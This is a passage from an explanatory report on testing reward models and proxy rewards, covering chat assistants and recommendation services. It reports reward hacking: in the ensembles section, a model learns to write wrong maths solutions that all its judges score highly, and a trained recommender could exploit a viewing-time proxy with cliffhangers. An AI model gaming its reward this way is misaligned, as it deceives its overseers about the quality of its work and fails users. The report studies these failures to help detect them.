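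A similar effect appeared with a language model that had to satisfy two writing constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while giving credit only for satisfying both could teach it both. In other cases half credit worked better, so neither rule is safe to use without first checking how often the assistant already succeeds.

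Shang and colleagues used these ideas to adjust the accuracy test. In their version, a mistake doesn't count if every worse answer scores below the average for the assistant's own answers. This version usually predicted results better than plain accuracy did, though the correlations stayed below 0.4.

A developer can still use accuracy to discard weak candidates. The developer should then sample answers from the assistant that will learn from the reward model, measure how widely their scores vary, and have people read the highest-scoring ones. Including more than two answers per prompt also helps, according to Wen and colleagues. Their results give less support to taking all the test answers from the assistant itself, which raised the rank correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64.

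### What ensembles repair

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, usually by taking their average or minimum. Averaging reduces random errors. If five reward models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.45. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.82, and adding more such models cannot lower it below 0.77.

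The gain in accuracy from combining judges can be small. In tests by Frick and colleagues, a group of language-model judges agreed with human preferences 68.6% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the best single judge using the same instructions. Razin and colleagues suggest that combining scores has another benefit, because a combined score is less likely to be nearly the same for all of the assistant's answers.

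Training an ensemble of full-sized reward models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less because their models share most of their network and differ only in a final layer or a small set of added weights. Another method averages the weights of several trained models into one. These methods tend to make the models more alike. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that ensembles whose models differ only in their final training reflect uncertainty due to the limited number of comparisons, but not uncertainty about what the underlying language model learned earlier. The paper compares them with ensembles whose models also differ in that earlier training, and finds several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles do not prevent.

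More varied judges may not solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models scored another model's solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, apparently because the model had learned to produce wrong solutions that all the judges scored highly.

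The procedure also doesn't correct errors in the human comparisons. If raters prefer confident answers whether or not they are right, every reward model trained on their choices will learn to reward confidence. The developer needs different evidence, such as comparisons by experts who have time to check the facts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends updating the reward model during training so that it can learn from the new kinds of answers the assistant starts to write.

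### Testing a recommendation reward on past experiments

For a recommendation service, a candidate reward might be a weighted sum of clicks, minutes watched, survey answers and return visits. The company may really care whether people are still satisfied users a year later. Ordinary records are a poor guide to the right weights because keen users both click more and stay longer, whatever the service recommends, much as severity of illness confounds hospital records.

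Large services have better evidence from their past randomised experiments. Each experiment randomly assigned users to one of two versions of the service, so differences between the groups reflect the change being tested, apart from noise. If the company tracked the groups for long enough, it can check which short-term effects accompanied the long-term effect it wanted.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and D'Amour (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, give a method for combining short-term measures into a proxy for one that takes longer to observe. They first estimate the true effects in past experiments by removing noise from the observed effects. They then choose each measure's weight as an investor might choose a portfolio, accounting for the noise in the new experiment.

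Removing noise is necessary because an experiment's short-term and long-term results come from the same users. A group that happens to contain more enthusiasts will click more and return more. Suppose the true effects on clicks and returns are unrelated, the noise in each measurement has the same variance as the true effects, and the noise in clicks has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise in returns. The observed effects will then have a correlation of 0.4, and clicks will wrongly appear to be a useful proxy for returns.

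Noise changes the weights. Suppose a company has two short-term measures, clicks and a satisfaction survey. The true effects on them are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. If c is a measure's correlation with the long-term effect, its best weight is proportional to c / (1 + noise variance).

| | Clicks | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with long-term effect | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Noise variance in a small experiment | 0.04 | 2.25 |
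| Best weight in a small experiment | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Noise variance with ten times as many users | 0.004 | 0.225 |
| Best weight with ten times as many users | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The survey measures what the company wants much more closely than clicks do, but few people answer it, so the right weighting depends on the size of the experiment. Clicks should get slightly more weight than the survey in the small experiment, while the survey should get more than twice the weight of clicks in the large one.

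Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their method on a large collection of experiments from an industrial recommendation system, and their proxies compared favourably with several alternatives. A team can run a similar check on its own candidates without involving new users. It can set the weights using older experiments, then count how often, in newer experiments, each weighting picks the version that did better in the long run.

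The method assumes that the new experiment resembles the old ones, which is less likely when the proxy is used as a reward than when it is used only as a measurement. Past changes to a service might have raised viewing time by 1% or 2%, but a policy trained to maximise viewing time could raise it by 30% in ways no earlier experiment tried, such as recommending videos that end on a cliffhanger. A weighting that is accurate for small changes can therefore still train a bad policy. The team should either keep the trained policy's recommendations fairly close to those in past experiments or use the proxy to screen separate rewards instead of training on it.

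### Which systems still finish with a live test

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) uses language models to design rewards for a recommendation service. It contrasts this task with those of Eureka and LEARN-Opt, whose simulators return results immediately. User satisfaction has no clear measure, and evidence about it takes days or weeks to arrive. The system therefore compares reward designs using proxy measures from past interactions, but the final check is still deployment to users. The proxies built by Tripuraneni and colleagues are also meant for live experiments, where they let experimenters decide sooner.

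Frick and colleagues also ended their study with a test on real users, who voted for six days without knowing which assistant had written each answer. The other studies of reward models described here relied on benchmarks or simulated measures of quality. These can show that an assistant gets mathematics problems wrong, but not that people come to depend on it too heavily.

Chat assistants and recommendation services have far more data than an intensive-care unit and can easily run small trials. They can also record the exact probability with which they showed each item, while a hospital has to estimate the probabilities of its clinicians' choices. If a service showed a video with probability 0.02 and a new policy would show it with probability 0.06, the importance weight is exactly 3. Exact probabilities help less with long answers from a chat assistant, because the ratios for each word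 multiply. If a new version makes each of 200 words 5% more likely, the weight for the whole answer is about 17,000.

The service also influences the behaviour that it later uses as evidence. Suppose it mostly recommends short videos for a year and users lose patience with long ones. Its records will show that people prefer short videos. Importance weighting can correct for how often the service showed each kind, but not for the change in taste, and a reward for return visits would count a growing habit as success. To measure the change, the company could keep a randomly chosen group on a more varied mix for the whole year and survey both groups. That takes as long as many medical trials, and most users would still be shown mostly short videos during that year.
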